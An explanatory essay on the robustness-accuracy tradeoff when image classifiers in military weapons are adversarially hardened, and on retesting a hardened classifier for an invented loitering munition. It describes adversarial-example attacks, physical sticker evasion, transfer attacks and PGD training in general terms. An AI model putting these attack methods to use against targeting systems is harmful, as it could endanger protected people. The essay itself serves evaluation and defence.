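# Robustness-accuracy tradeoffs and the retesting of hardened military AI models

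## Two kinds of test evidence, and what hardening changes

Adversarial hardening is any change engineers make to a machine-learning model, or to the processing around it, to help the model withstand inputs an opponent has crafted to make it fail. Image classifiers in weapons are obvious candidates because opponents have good reason to fool them. Hardening usually also changes how the model handles natural inputs, which arise in use and which nobody crafted to cause an error. It tends to lower clean accuracy, the share of natural inputs the model gets right.

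During development, this is one of many tradeoffs engineers make. It becomes awkward once the model has passed an acceptance test, because the result describes one version of the model, with fixed weights (the numbers a network acquires in training), thresholds and processing steps. If engineers retrain the weights, add an input filter or move a decision threshold, they create a new version that has not been through the acceptance test. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists both sensitivity to small input changes and the rapid pace of configuration changes among the reasons test teams struggle to generalise from particular tests.

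### Adversarial examples and threat models

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly and used optimisation to search for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. They found a change that was hard to see for every network they studied and every sample they tried. In one set of photographs altered this way, the network labelled every picture an ostrich.

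They compared these changes with random noise. A classifier was still right about half the time on handwritten digits with so much noise that a person could hardly read them. Crafted changes about a sixteenth as large brought its accuracy to zero. The size of a change therefore matters much less than its direction, and hardly any random change points in a direction that causes errors. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) includes this idea in its definition of adversarial examples, which are made with "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations".

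An opponent on a battlefield has to change the scene itself, because they can't edit the image inside a munition's processor. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes several such physical attacks in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In one, researchers evaded a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on signs. Physical attacks are harder to build because the pattern has to keep working across distances, angles and lighting. However, the attacker doesn't need a copy of the model. It is often enough to train a substitute and craft an attack against it, which may then transfer to the original. Szegedy and colleagues found that transfer was very uneven, with examples crafted against one digit classifier producing error rates from 2% to 87% in others.

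A claim that a model withstands attack means nothing unless it specifies which attacks. A threat model specifies them by setting limits on what the attacker knows and can change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) also includes the attacker's goals, which matter a good deal for a weapon. An attacker might want a tank classified as a lorry to protect the tank, or an ambulance classified as a tank so that the weapon targets the ambulance, and a model might resist one attack and not the other. The paper advises assuming a "white-box" attacker, who knows the whole defence. That seems right for munitions, since adversaries will recover some that fail to explode.

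Most research defines the attacker's capabilities by limiting how much each pixel may change. A digital image usually stores each pixel as three numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. A limit of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each number by up to 8, about 3% of the range, choosing the direction separately for each. A limit of 4/255 allows half that. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of hardened models, uses 8/255 for two collections of very small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. These limits come from earlier work, which set them low enough that the correct label should stay the same.

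A per-pixel limit such as 4/255 does not constrain someone painting a vehicle, and Carlini and colleagues concede that such limits match real threats poorly. They argue that a model which fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too. If that is right, failing a test at 4/255 is a bad sign for a munition that will meet painted tarpaulins, but passing is only weak evidence that it will cope with them.

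### How adversarial training works

Among the ways of hardening a model, adversarial training is the one that researchers have studied most. It means training the model on inputs altered to make it fail. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the standard formulation:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

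Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's weights, and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. $S$ is the set of changes $\delta$ that the threat model allows. The inner maximum is the attack, which holds the weights fixed and looks for the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to minimize this worst-case loss, averaged over the images.

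No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so in practice a short loop stands in for it, known as projected gradient descent. With the settings that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, it runs as follows:

1. Take a training image and shift each pixel value at random, by no more than 8.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For each value, its sign shows whether raising or lowering that value would make the model's answer worse.
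3. Move every value by 2 in the harmful direction.
4. If a value now lies more than 8 away from the original image, pull it back to the limit.
5. Go back to step 2, until the image has moved seven times.

The weights stay fixed until the altered image is ready. The training program then feeds the model that image with its correct label and makes an ordinary training update. The update leaves the old attack slightly out of date, because it was computed for the previous weights, so the program repeats the loop on the next batch. This takes roughly eight gradient computations for each one in ordinary training.

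One shortcut for reducing the compute used in adversarial training can mislead evaluators. Training takes much less compute if the inner loop takes a single large step instead of several small ones, but the model can learn to resist only that one-step attack. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes how accuracy against the one-step attack then rises, sometimes above clean accuracy, while accuracy against multi-step attacks falls to nearly 0%. A tester who attacked such a model only with the method used to train it would report an excellent result for a model with almost no robustness.

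This procedure will probably also change the model's accuracy on natural images, because the model uses the same weights for every input and, in the scheme of Mądry and colleagues, the altered images replace the originals in training. Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced a digit classifier's errors on ordinary test images, but on harder tasks accuracy usually falls. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports mean losses of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points against comparable unhardened models, depending on the benchmark.

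### What a clean run of random trials supports

Acceptance trials start from an operational profile, the distribution of situations the system will meet in use. For a weapon that looks for vehicles, the profile would cover terrain, season, time of day, viewing angle, weather, and the mix of vehicles on the roads. Testers draw situations from it at random, run the system on each, and count failures. Because the draw is random, they can generalize from these trials to the rest of the profile.

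Suppose that a version fails with probability $p$ on a situation drawn from the profile. If the trials are independent, it gets through $n$ of them without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. After a clean run nobody knows $p$, but large values have become hard to believe, since they would have made a clean run unlikely. The convention is to draw the line where a clean run would have had only a 5% chance. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, sets out the equation:

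$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

This $p$ is the upper confidence bound at 95%, the highest failure rate still compatible with the results at that level of confidence. For $n = 3{,}000$ it comes to 0.0998%, just under one in a thousand. The same sum works backwards: with a true failure rate of exactly 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 clean trials would be $0.999^{3000}$, or 4.97%. (The smallest number of clean trials that supports "below 0.1%" is 2,995, so 3,000 is that figure rounded up.)

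A shortcut called the rule of three puts the bound at about $3/n$. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it for more than 30 cases, to surgeons who have yet to see a particular complication and might conclude that it never happens. At 30 cases the shortcut gives 10% and the exact formula gives 9.5%, and by 3,000 the difference hardly matters. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) also described the rule as very accurate for large $n$ in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*.

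The 95% describes the rule the testers follow. If they applied it to many versions whose true failure rate was 0.1% or worse, they would wrongly pass fewer than one in twenty. It does not mean that this particular version has a 95% probability of being good enough. A natural-reliability claim is a statement of this kind, backed by random trials, that the failure rate on the operational profile is below a limit.

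O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, a statistics textbook's summary, lists the conditions for using the formula: independent events, two possible outcomes, and a constant probability. Independence fails if the "3,000 trials" are 3,000 consecutive video frames from one flight, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. A constant probability requires testing a single version of the model. If engineers retrained it after trial 1,500, the clean run would belong to two models, each with its own $p$, and the formula would apply to neither over the full 3,000 trials.

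American rules for testing AI-enabled weapons partly meet these conditions. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires testers to hold back an independent dataset that is "operationally representative", shares no items with the training data, and is kept from the developers. (The department is now called the Department of War, and its *DoW Manuals & Publications* listed no amendment to this manual as of July 2026.) The dataset must also include examples unlike those in the training data. Such examples help testers find weaknesses, but any that are added deliberately need to be counted separately, because the bound holds for random draws from the profile and over-sampling unusual scenes changes the distribution.

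### What a search for failures supports

Random trials are poor at finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, for which a million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. This may be tolerable for accidents, since the failure will rarely occur in the field either, but not when an opponent can find the one bad input and produce it on demand. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image will hardly ever hit but an optimiser can find efficiently.

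Adversarial testing therefore searches for bad cases instead of sampling. The tester attacks each input in a set, within the threat model, and reports robust accuracy, the share that the model still gets right under the stated attack. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks run in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. An image counts as right only if all four attacks fail.

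The resulting number depends on how thoroughly the tester searches for a successful attack. Mądry and colleagues attacked one hardened CIFAR-10 network several times under the same limit of 8. The network classified 56.1% of images correctly against a one-step attack, 50.0% against the seven-step loop used in its training, and 45.8% against a twenty-step version. Each figure is what Croce and colleagues call an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and its tightness depends on the attack. Mathematical certification gives lower bounds, but they are often very pessimistic.

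Both kinds of test can make a model look better than it is. The random trials have a known risk of passing a bad version, 5% by design, but when an attack fails, nobody can calculate the chance that a cleverer one would have worked. NIST describes how a single team of researchers got round 13 published defences by tailoring its attacks to each. An adversarial claim is a claim that the model withstands attacks within a given threat model. Without a proof, it means at best that capable people tried hard to break the model and failed.

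Robust accuracy doesn't give a failure rate for the field either. A figure of 45.8% doesn't mean that the system will be wrong on 54.2% of its missions, because the opponent decides whether and where to attack and may not attack every image. Testers could include attacks in the operational profile, for example by assuming that 2% of vehicles carry a deceptive pattern, but the formula's bound would then hold only for an opponent who used those patterns at that rate. A real opponent will learn which patterns work, use those more, and replace the others. I think the two claims therefore can't be treated as one number, though including known enemy tricks in the random trials can still be useful.

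Neither claim implies the other. The digit networks that Szegedy and colleagues reduced to zero accuracy had made errors on fewer than 2% of ordinary test images. Conversely, Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against a strong attack sometimes gave the same answer to every image. No attacker can change such a network's output, but the network is useless. A weapon programme needs both kinds of evidence, and the Department of Defense asks for both. Its manual calls for representative test data and makes evasion attacks a mandatory part of live-fire testing.

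### Versions A and B

In an invented example, a loitering munition (a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target) has an onboard classifier that picks out vehicles and nominates them for engagement. The classifier's worst possible error is to nominate a protected vehicle, such as an ambulance. Version A is the classifier that went through acceptance. Testers drew 3,000 encounters with protected vehicles at random from the operational profile, and version A made no wrong nominations. That supports a natural-reliability claim of fewer than one wrong nomination per thousand such encounters, at 95% confidence.

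The wording "such encounters" matters because the bound depends on how many trials involve protected vehicles. If the testers had drawn 3,000 encounters with vehicles of every kind, and only a tenth of those vehicles had been protected, 300 trials would have tested for this error, and the bound per protected vehicle would be about 1%. The claim also does not cover how often A overlooks real targets.

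Suppose that a red team, a group playing the opponent, finds small crafted changes to the input that make A nominate an ambulance. This doesn't contradict the 3,000 clean trials, which contained no crafted inputs. The developers respond with adversarial training, starting from A's weights and using a limit of 4/255, to produce version B. They leave the thresholds and the camera processing unchanged. When the red team attacks B, most of its attacks fail.

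A's acceptance result should not be assumed to hold for B, because hardening could add more errors than A's claim allows. The smallest average loss that Bunzel reports, 3.5 percentage points, is 35 extra errors per thousand images, and A's claim allows less than one. The comparison is crude, since a benchmark counts every confusion between any two classes, and B might have improved on ambulances while getting worse at telling lorries apart. But a drop of 0.2 points in accuracy on protected vehicles would be enough to make the claim false, and few developers would notice a drop that small in an average.

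The 3,000 trials of A should still be useful evidence about B, because B started from A's weights and probably gives the same answer as A in most scenes. But B itself has had no random trials. How much of what the testers learned about A holds for B, and what would it take to establish the rest?

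## Why adversarial training can lower accuracy on ordinary inputs

Adversarial training can raise or lower accuracy on natural images, depending on the amount of training data. It may help when data is scarce because the altered images carry correct labels and so act as extra examples. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that when they trained digit classifiers on few images, the adversarially trained ones did better on ordinary test images. The advantage shrank as they added training data, and eventually the adversarially trained classifiers did worse.

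Researchers disagree about why adversarial training can lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. Some think accuracy and robustness conflict in the task itself, so any hardening will reduce accuracy. Others attribute the loss to current training methods or a shortage of data. If they are right, a weapon programme might be able to harden its classifier without losing accuracy.

### A task where the conflict is certain

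Tsipras and colleagues built an artificial task in which they could prove that the conflict exists. Every input belongs to one of two classes, +1 or −1. It has one reliable feature, which equals the class with probability $p$ = 0.95 and otherwise has the opposite sign. It also has a large number $d$ of weak features, each drawn at random from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred a tiny distance $\eta$ from zero on the side of the correct class.

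If $\eta$ = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign about 51% of the time. But the average of 10,000 such features has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its centre lies three standard deviations from zero and its sign is right 99.87% of the time. A developer who cares only about clean accuracy should therefore use the average and give the reliable feature little weight.

Now suppose that an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06, which is twice $\eta$. That is enough to move the centre of the weak features from +0.03 to −0.03, where they look exactly like those of the other class. Their average is now right 0.13% of the time. The reliable feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature gets 95% of inputs right with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, in this task, adversarial training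 of a simple linear classifier leads to 95% on both measures, which lowers clean accuracy by almost five points.

Their main theorem covers every possible classifier, including those that mix the two kinds of feature. If $e$ is the largest error rate allowed on natural inputs, then

$$\text{clean accuracy} \ge 1-e \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,e$$

When $p$ = 0.95, the fraction is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. This limit rises to 76% for a classifier with 96% clean accuracy, and to 95% for one with 95% clean accuracy.

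The 19% figure comes from inputs on which the reliable feature points to one class and the weak features point to the other. About 5% of natural inputs are like this, and on those the weak features are right. Under attack, 95% of inputs are like this, and the reliable feature is right. No classifier can tell whether such an input is natural or attacked. A classifier that follows the reliable feature on a fifth of these inputs gets 1% of natural inputs wrong (a fifth of 5%) and 19% of attacked inputs right (a fifth of 95%).

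The theorem holds for any training method and any amount of data, but Tsipras and colleagues designed the task so that accuracy and robustness conflict. The reliable feature is wrong 5% of the time and no other information survives the attack, so no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The conflict shrinks if the task has a second reliable feature or the attacker is weaker. The theorem therefore matters for a munition only if real images resemble this task.

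### Fragile features in real photographs

There is good evidence that they do in one respect, which is that real photographs contain predictive features that an attacker can reverse. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and non-robust if the changes allowed to an attacker can undo that correlation. They tested for such features with CIFAR-10, which has ten classes:

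1. Take a training image, for example of a dog, and pick a class at random, for example "cat".
2. Craft a small change that makes a conventionally trained network answer "cat". A person still sees a dog.
3. Label the altered image "cat", and do the same for the rest of the training set.
4. Train a new network on these images, which look mislabelled to a person, and test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

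The new network classified 63.3% of the ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained in the usual way. The crafted changes must therefore have contained real information that a network can use to recognize cats.

The crafted changes might also have contained a little of what a person would recognise as a cat. To control for this, Ilyas and colleagues replaced the random choice with a fixed rule, so that, for example, every dog became a "cat". Anything visible in the images then pointed to the wrong answer, but the network still got 43.7% right.

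Adversarial training teaches a network to stop using such features, which probably lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) tested a remedy based on this idea, restricting the crafted changes during training so that they don't erase the meaningful parts of each image. Clean accuracy rose, and robust accuracy held steady or improved. In the invented munition, fragile features might be faint regularities in how the camera renders painted metal. They would help version A in its acceptance trials, but no one looking at the images would notice them.

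Fragile features probably don't explain every successful attack. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates out "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights and use no feature of the data. Repairing a blind spot need not reduce accuracy. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether fragile features are useful in the way natural image features are. Ilyas and colleagues themselves describe a task with fragile features where a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but only robust training finds it. Evidence of fragile features in the munition's imagery would therefore make a loss of accuracy more likely, but not certain.

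### The dial that developers set

Whatever the cause of the loss, developers have some control over its size. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start by splitting the errors a model makes under attack:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

Natural error is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right without an attack, but that an allowed change can push across the decision boundary, where its answer switches. A model with 90% clean accuracy and 50% robust accuracy has 50% robust error, the sum of 10% natural error and 40% boundary error. Robust error is the sum of these two terms for every model, but this does not imply that reducing one increases the other. A developer who could reduce both would face no tradeoff.

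Their training method, TRADES, gives each kind of error its own term:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\, L\big(f(x),\,y\big) \;+\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\max_{x'} L\big(f(x),\,f(x')\big) \Big]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's output for a natural image $x$, $x'$ is any version of that image within the attack limit, and the other symbols keep their earlier meanings. The left-hand term penalises wrong answers on natural images. The right-hand term penalises the largest shift in the model's output that the attacker can cause, whether or not that output was correct. The weight $1/\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. When it is near zero, the method is almost the same as ordinary training, but when it is very high, the model can achieve the lowest loss by giving the same answer for every image.

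Between these extremes, further increases in $1/\lambda$ add less robustness. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues raised $1/\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1, which increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 44.7% and reduced clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0%. Going from 1 to 5 added only 6.0 points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points. On handwritten digits, going from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by a quarter of a point. The accuracy lost to hardening therefore depends partly on the setting the developer chooses. An evaluator who receives version B should ask which setting the developer chose and which others they tried, since each setting produces a different version.

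Zhang and colleagues also show that a real conflict is possible, using a toy task in which two classes alternate along a line in strips exactly as wide as the attack limit. The perfect classifier makes no errors on ordinary inputs, but its robust accuracy is zero because an attacker can always push an input into a neighbouring strip, which belongs to the other class. A classifier that always answers "positive" is right half the time, whatever the attacker does.

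### Whether real classes lie that close together

In common image collections, images from different classes don't seem to lie within the usual attack limit of each other. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance between such images as the largest difference in any single pixel value. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest pair differed by 54/255, nearly seven times the usual attack limit of 8/255. In a set of house-number photographs, the closest pair differed by about three times the limit, after the researchers removed three duplicated or very noisy images.

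They then proved that if images of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, there is a classifier that gets every image right and withstands any change smaller than $r$. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible image. If an attacker alters a picture of an ambulance by less than $r$, the result is still more than $r$ from a picture of anything else, so the nearest possible image is still an ambulance. Yang and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff in image classification is not intrinsic. They point out that Tsipras and colleagues' task lacks this separation because its bell curves overlap.

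The proof is sound, but constructing its classifier requires knowing every image that could belong to each class. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements cover only the images in the collections and don't guarantee perfect results on the distribution those images came from.

That caveat is serious because wide gaps between images in a dataset are weak evidence that a robust and accurate classifier exists. Suppose someone drew 50,000 examples from the artificial task above, with its 10,000 weak features. Even the closest pair from opposite classes would typically differ by about 4 on at least one feature, roughly 70 times the attack limit of 0.06, because random examples with so many features are nearly always far apart. The sample would easily pass the separation test, yet the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues would still apply.

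Human vision is a better argument that accuracy and robustness can be combined. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) note that researchers usually limit attacks to changes a person will not notice, which makes human vision both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues counter that networks already beat people on some benchmarks, perhaps by using fragile features that people ignore. A robust classifier as good as a person might therefore still be less accurate than version A, which is claimed to make fewer than one wrong nomination in a thousand.

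### Losses that come from limited data

Even when a perfect robust solution exists, training may not find it. Raghunathan and colleagues use a simple example to show how adding correct information can make a model worse. In the example, the true rule is $y = \theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2 + \theta_3 x_3$, with $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = 0$, and the training data determine only $\theta_3$. The learning method picks the smallest weights that fit the data, so it sets both unknown weights to zero, which is correct for $\theta_2$ but not for $\theta_1$.

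Adding one more training example, with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, $x_3 = 0$ and the correct answer, 1, teaches the method that the first two weights add up to 1. The smallest weights that satisfy this are a half each, so the estimate of $\theta_1$ improves and the estimate of $\theta_2$ gets worse. If $x_2$ has more than three times the variance of $x_1$ in ordinary use, the average squared error goes up. This happens because the data are too few to determine the rule and the smallest weights that fit them are a poor choice, even though the extra example is correct and the task contains no conflict.

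If this happens in real networks, more data should reduce the loss in accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues found that it did on CIFAR-10, where the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training narrowed as they added labelled images. This seems to conflict with Tsipras and colleagues' finding that hardened models fell behind as data increased, but both could be right. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a proof by Min and others that, for weak attackers in a simple model, the gap first widens with more data and then closes.

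Because labelled images are expensive, Raghunathan and colleagues used unlabelled ones. They trained an ordinary model, used it to label 500,000 extra images, and adversarially trained a new model on all the data. Adding the extra images to adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8% and robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%. They also proved that this method removes the tradeoff in linear regression, assuming noiseless labels and unlimited unlabelled data. With real images, some loss remained. An ordinary model reached 95.2% clean accuracy without the extra images and 96.4% with them, so when both models used the extra images, the gap was 4.6 points. For the munition, developers could use version A to label surveillance footage for training version B, but B's training data would then include A's labelling errors.

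*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows that a task can require extra data for robustness whatever the learning algorithm. In the paper's main model, each class is a cloud of points around its own centre, and a single labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% error on ordinary inputs. Learning a robust classifier takes roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as many examples, where $d$ is the number of values in each input. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55. When every value is black or white, however, a classifier that first rounds its inputs can be robust with no more data than an ordinary classifier needs, which may be why digit classifiers are so easy to harden.

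Schmidt and colleagues' result concerns how hard robustness is to learn. Alone, it doesn't imply that clean accuracy must fall; that requires an argument like Raghunathan and colleagues'. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also stresses the amount of training data. The network may also be too simple to represent a robust solution, an idea of Nakkiran's that *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) discusses. Raghunathan and colleagues doubt that this is the main problem, since large networks can fit even random labels.

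Hardened networks seem to overfit, as we would expect if they had too little training data. Yang and colleagues found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.8% of its training images correctly but only 83.5% of new ones. That gap of 16 points compares with 6 for ordinary training. Dropout, a standard remedy that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised accuracy on new images to 85.2%, still below the ordinary network's score of almost 94%.

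More data will not always prevent the loss of accuracy. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, for some tasks in an artificial family, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by a fixed amount even with infinite data. For other tasks in the family, it does not lower clean accuracy at all.

### Faults in the training process

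Researchers have recently looked for causes inside the training process, usually testing an explanation by building a fix. In *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train on natural and crafted images together. Each kind of image pushes the model's weights in some direction, and the update is a weighted average of the two pushes. If the pushes are equal and opposite, they cancel and training stalls. They proved that the conflict between the pushes has an upper limit, which grows with the square of the attack size. This doesn't prove that the conflict itself must grow, but it did grow in a small experiment with handwritten 1s and 2s, and clean and robust accuracy both fell. A modified update that reduces the conflict improved both kinds of accuracy.

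However, gradient conflict may not be the main problem. Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, also found this conflict in over 40% of one network's weights, but removing most of it lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.9% to 82.5%. They had more success changing batch normalization, which rescales values inside the network using averages over the current batch of images. Averages taken over natural and crafted images together may suit neither. Using separate averages raised clean accuracy to 84.4%, and also removing most of the gradient conflict raised it to 85.5%.

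Another explanation is that hardened models become too insensitive to changes in the image. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, measured how far an attack shifted a hardened network's raw scores. They found smaller shifts on images where the attack succeeded than on those where it failed, contrary to the usual view that attacks succeed on images the network has not yet learned to treat consistently. They argue that training had made the network ignore the crafted changes so thoroughly that it could no longer use them to place the decision boundary sensibly. Letting the scores change gradually as the image changes improved accuracy on both ordinary and attacked images. The measurement alone is weaker evidence, because an image that starts near the boundary needs only a small shift to cross it.

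In a follow-up, *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified the training images whose classification could be flipped by an attack a tenth of the usual size. Weakening the crafted changes to these borderline images hardly affected the final model's robustness but could improve its clean accuracy. They attribute the lost accuracy to a mismatch between the input images and the latent space, where the network represents them internally. Ordinary adversarial training keeps the representation fixed while the image changes, so distances in the latent space no longer correspond to differences between images. For the munition, the borderline images might well be those of ambulances that resemble military vans. If so, full-strength adversarial training could lower accuracy on the images that matter most to the acceptance claim.

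All these fixes raised clean accuracy without giving up robustness, so at least part of the usual loss is avoidable, though none of them shows that all of it is. In October 2026, Wang, Ding and Wang still described the tradeoff as persistent in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*. They also found that about two-thirds of the training signal from crafted images went to just 5% of one network's weights. Setting those weights to zero cut robust accuracy from 43.6% to 3.7% and clean accuracy from 85.0% to 29.8%. The weights that matter most for robustness are evidently important for natural images too, which makes it hard to change robustness without affecting clean accuracy.

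### What an evaluator can infer about version B

B will probably be less accurate than A on natural inputs, since most experiments have found such a loss and there are several plausible mechanisms. But the loss can be tiny on easy tasks, and some kinds of hardening raise accuracy. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image, clean accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%.

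Developers can't calculate from theory how much accuracy a particular model will lose, because the loss depends on quantities that nobody knows. Suppose the munition's task had the structure that Tsipras and colleagues describe, and a classifier had to keep its natural error rate at 0.1%. If the robust feature were right 95% of the time, robust accuracy could be at most 1.9%, and useful hardening would be impossible without breaking the natural-reliability claim. At 99%, the limit would be 9.9%. At 99.9%, it would be 99.9%, and the conflict would almost disappear. No one knows how reliable an ambulance's robust features are in a munition's images from the air, so the developers will have to measure what hardening did to B.

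## Choosing a hardening method and measuring its cost in accuracy

To measure how hardening changed version B, the developers have to compare it with an unhardened model, and the result depends heavily on which unhardened model they choose. Papers on hardening usually compare a new model only with earlier hardened models, which hides the loss of clean accuracy. Bunzel built VanillaBench to compare hardened models with unhardened ones.

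### What 186 hardened models lost

VanillaBench covers all 186 adversarially trained models that Bunzel found on RobustBench, in four tracks. Three tracks limit how much an attack can change each pixel value. The fourth limits the combined size of all changes to an image, and its limit of 0.5 allows only a weaker attack. The gaps below are mean differences in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

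| Track | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to best unhardened model | Gap to median unhardened model | Gap to same architecture | Same architecture, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −12.0 | −11.4 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, combined limit | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −7.7 | −7.1 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −29.5 | −24.3 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
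| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −17.9 | −9.5 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

The ImageNet row is probably the most relevant to the munition, because ImageNet's photographs are the largest and the developers used the same attack limit for B. The average loss there is 17.9, 9.5 or 8.5 points, depending on the baseline. The gap to the best model is the accuracy a programme gives up by deploying a hardened model instead of the most accurate one available. The gap to the same architecture is a closer measure of the effect of hardening itself. The gap to the median is hard to interpret, because accuracy on the public leaderboard behind it ranges from 38.1% to 91.0% and the leaderboard includes models that learned from only a few examples.

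Bunzel also compared each hardened model with the best unhardened model of its year. The gaps hardly changed, because the best unhardened models appeared early and later ones did not surpass them. But the mean clean accuracy of hardened models on ImageNet rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024. The most robust hardened model has 62.1% robust accuracy, and its clean accuracy of 78.8% is still 12.2 points below that of the best unhardened model. RobustBench's newest entries date from 2024, so the averages may overstate the accuracy loss from current methods.

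The same-architecture figures are approximate. Bunzel found a published baseline for the exact architecture of only 90 models, used a related network as a proxy for another 94, and found no match for two. One common proxy is a 40-layer network standing in for a 70-layer network twice as wide. The larger network would probably have scored higher after ordinary training, so the proxy probably understates the loss. On CIFAR-100, excluding the proxies reduces the mean gap from 17.5 to 14.0 points, but only 10 of the 38 models remain, so the change may just reflect which models were left. Even exact matches compare models trained with different recipes and sometimes on different data. About a quarter of the hardened models in the two 8/255 tracks used extra training data.

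Bunzel counts two hardened models that beat their same-architecture baselines, by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.39 on ImageNet. The paper's own figures include a third, which beats its baseline by 0.17 points on CIFAR-10. These results are weak evidence that a model can be hardened without losing accuracy. The CIFAR-10 cases depend on proxies, since the best exact match in that track fell 0.84 points short of its baseline. The ImageNet case is an exact match, but many of the ImageNet baselines come from older training recipes, and a newer recipe could easily add 0.39 points.

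### Training an unhardened twin

A weapon programme can train its own baseline, an unhardened twin with the same architecture, data and training budget as the hardened model but no attacks in its training. Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026), in *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, trained such a twin while hardening models that locate a robot by matching its camera image to photographs of known places. Because they started from a released model, they gave the twin the same additional training without attacks, which separated the effect of hardening from the effect of further training.

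The munition's developers need the same separation, because B started from A's weights and any further training could have changed its behaviour. The difference between A and B shows whether A's acceptance claim is in danger. The difference between the twin and B shows how much of the change came from hardening, and so whether a different hardening method might avoid it. An evaluator could ask for the following:

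1. Before training starts, fix the threat model, the test images and the largest acceptable loss of clean accuracy.
2. Train the hardened model and the twin from the same starting weights, on the same images, for the same number of passes. Spend equal effort on tuning each, since settings that suit ordinary training may suit adversarial training badly.
3. Repeat both with several random seeds, which determine chance elements of training such as the order of the images.
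4. Test every model on the same natural images, none of which appeared in training, and attack every model with methods adapted to it.
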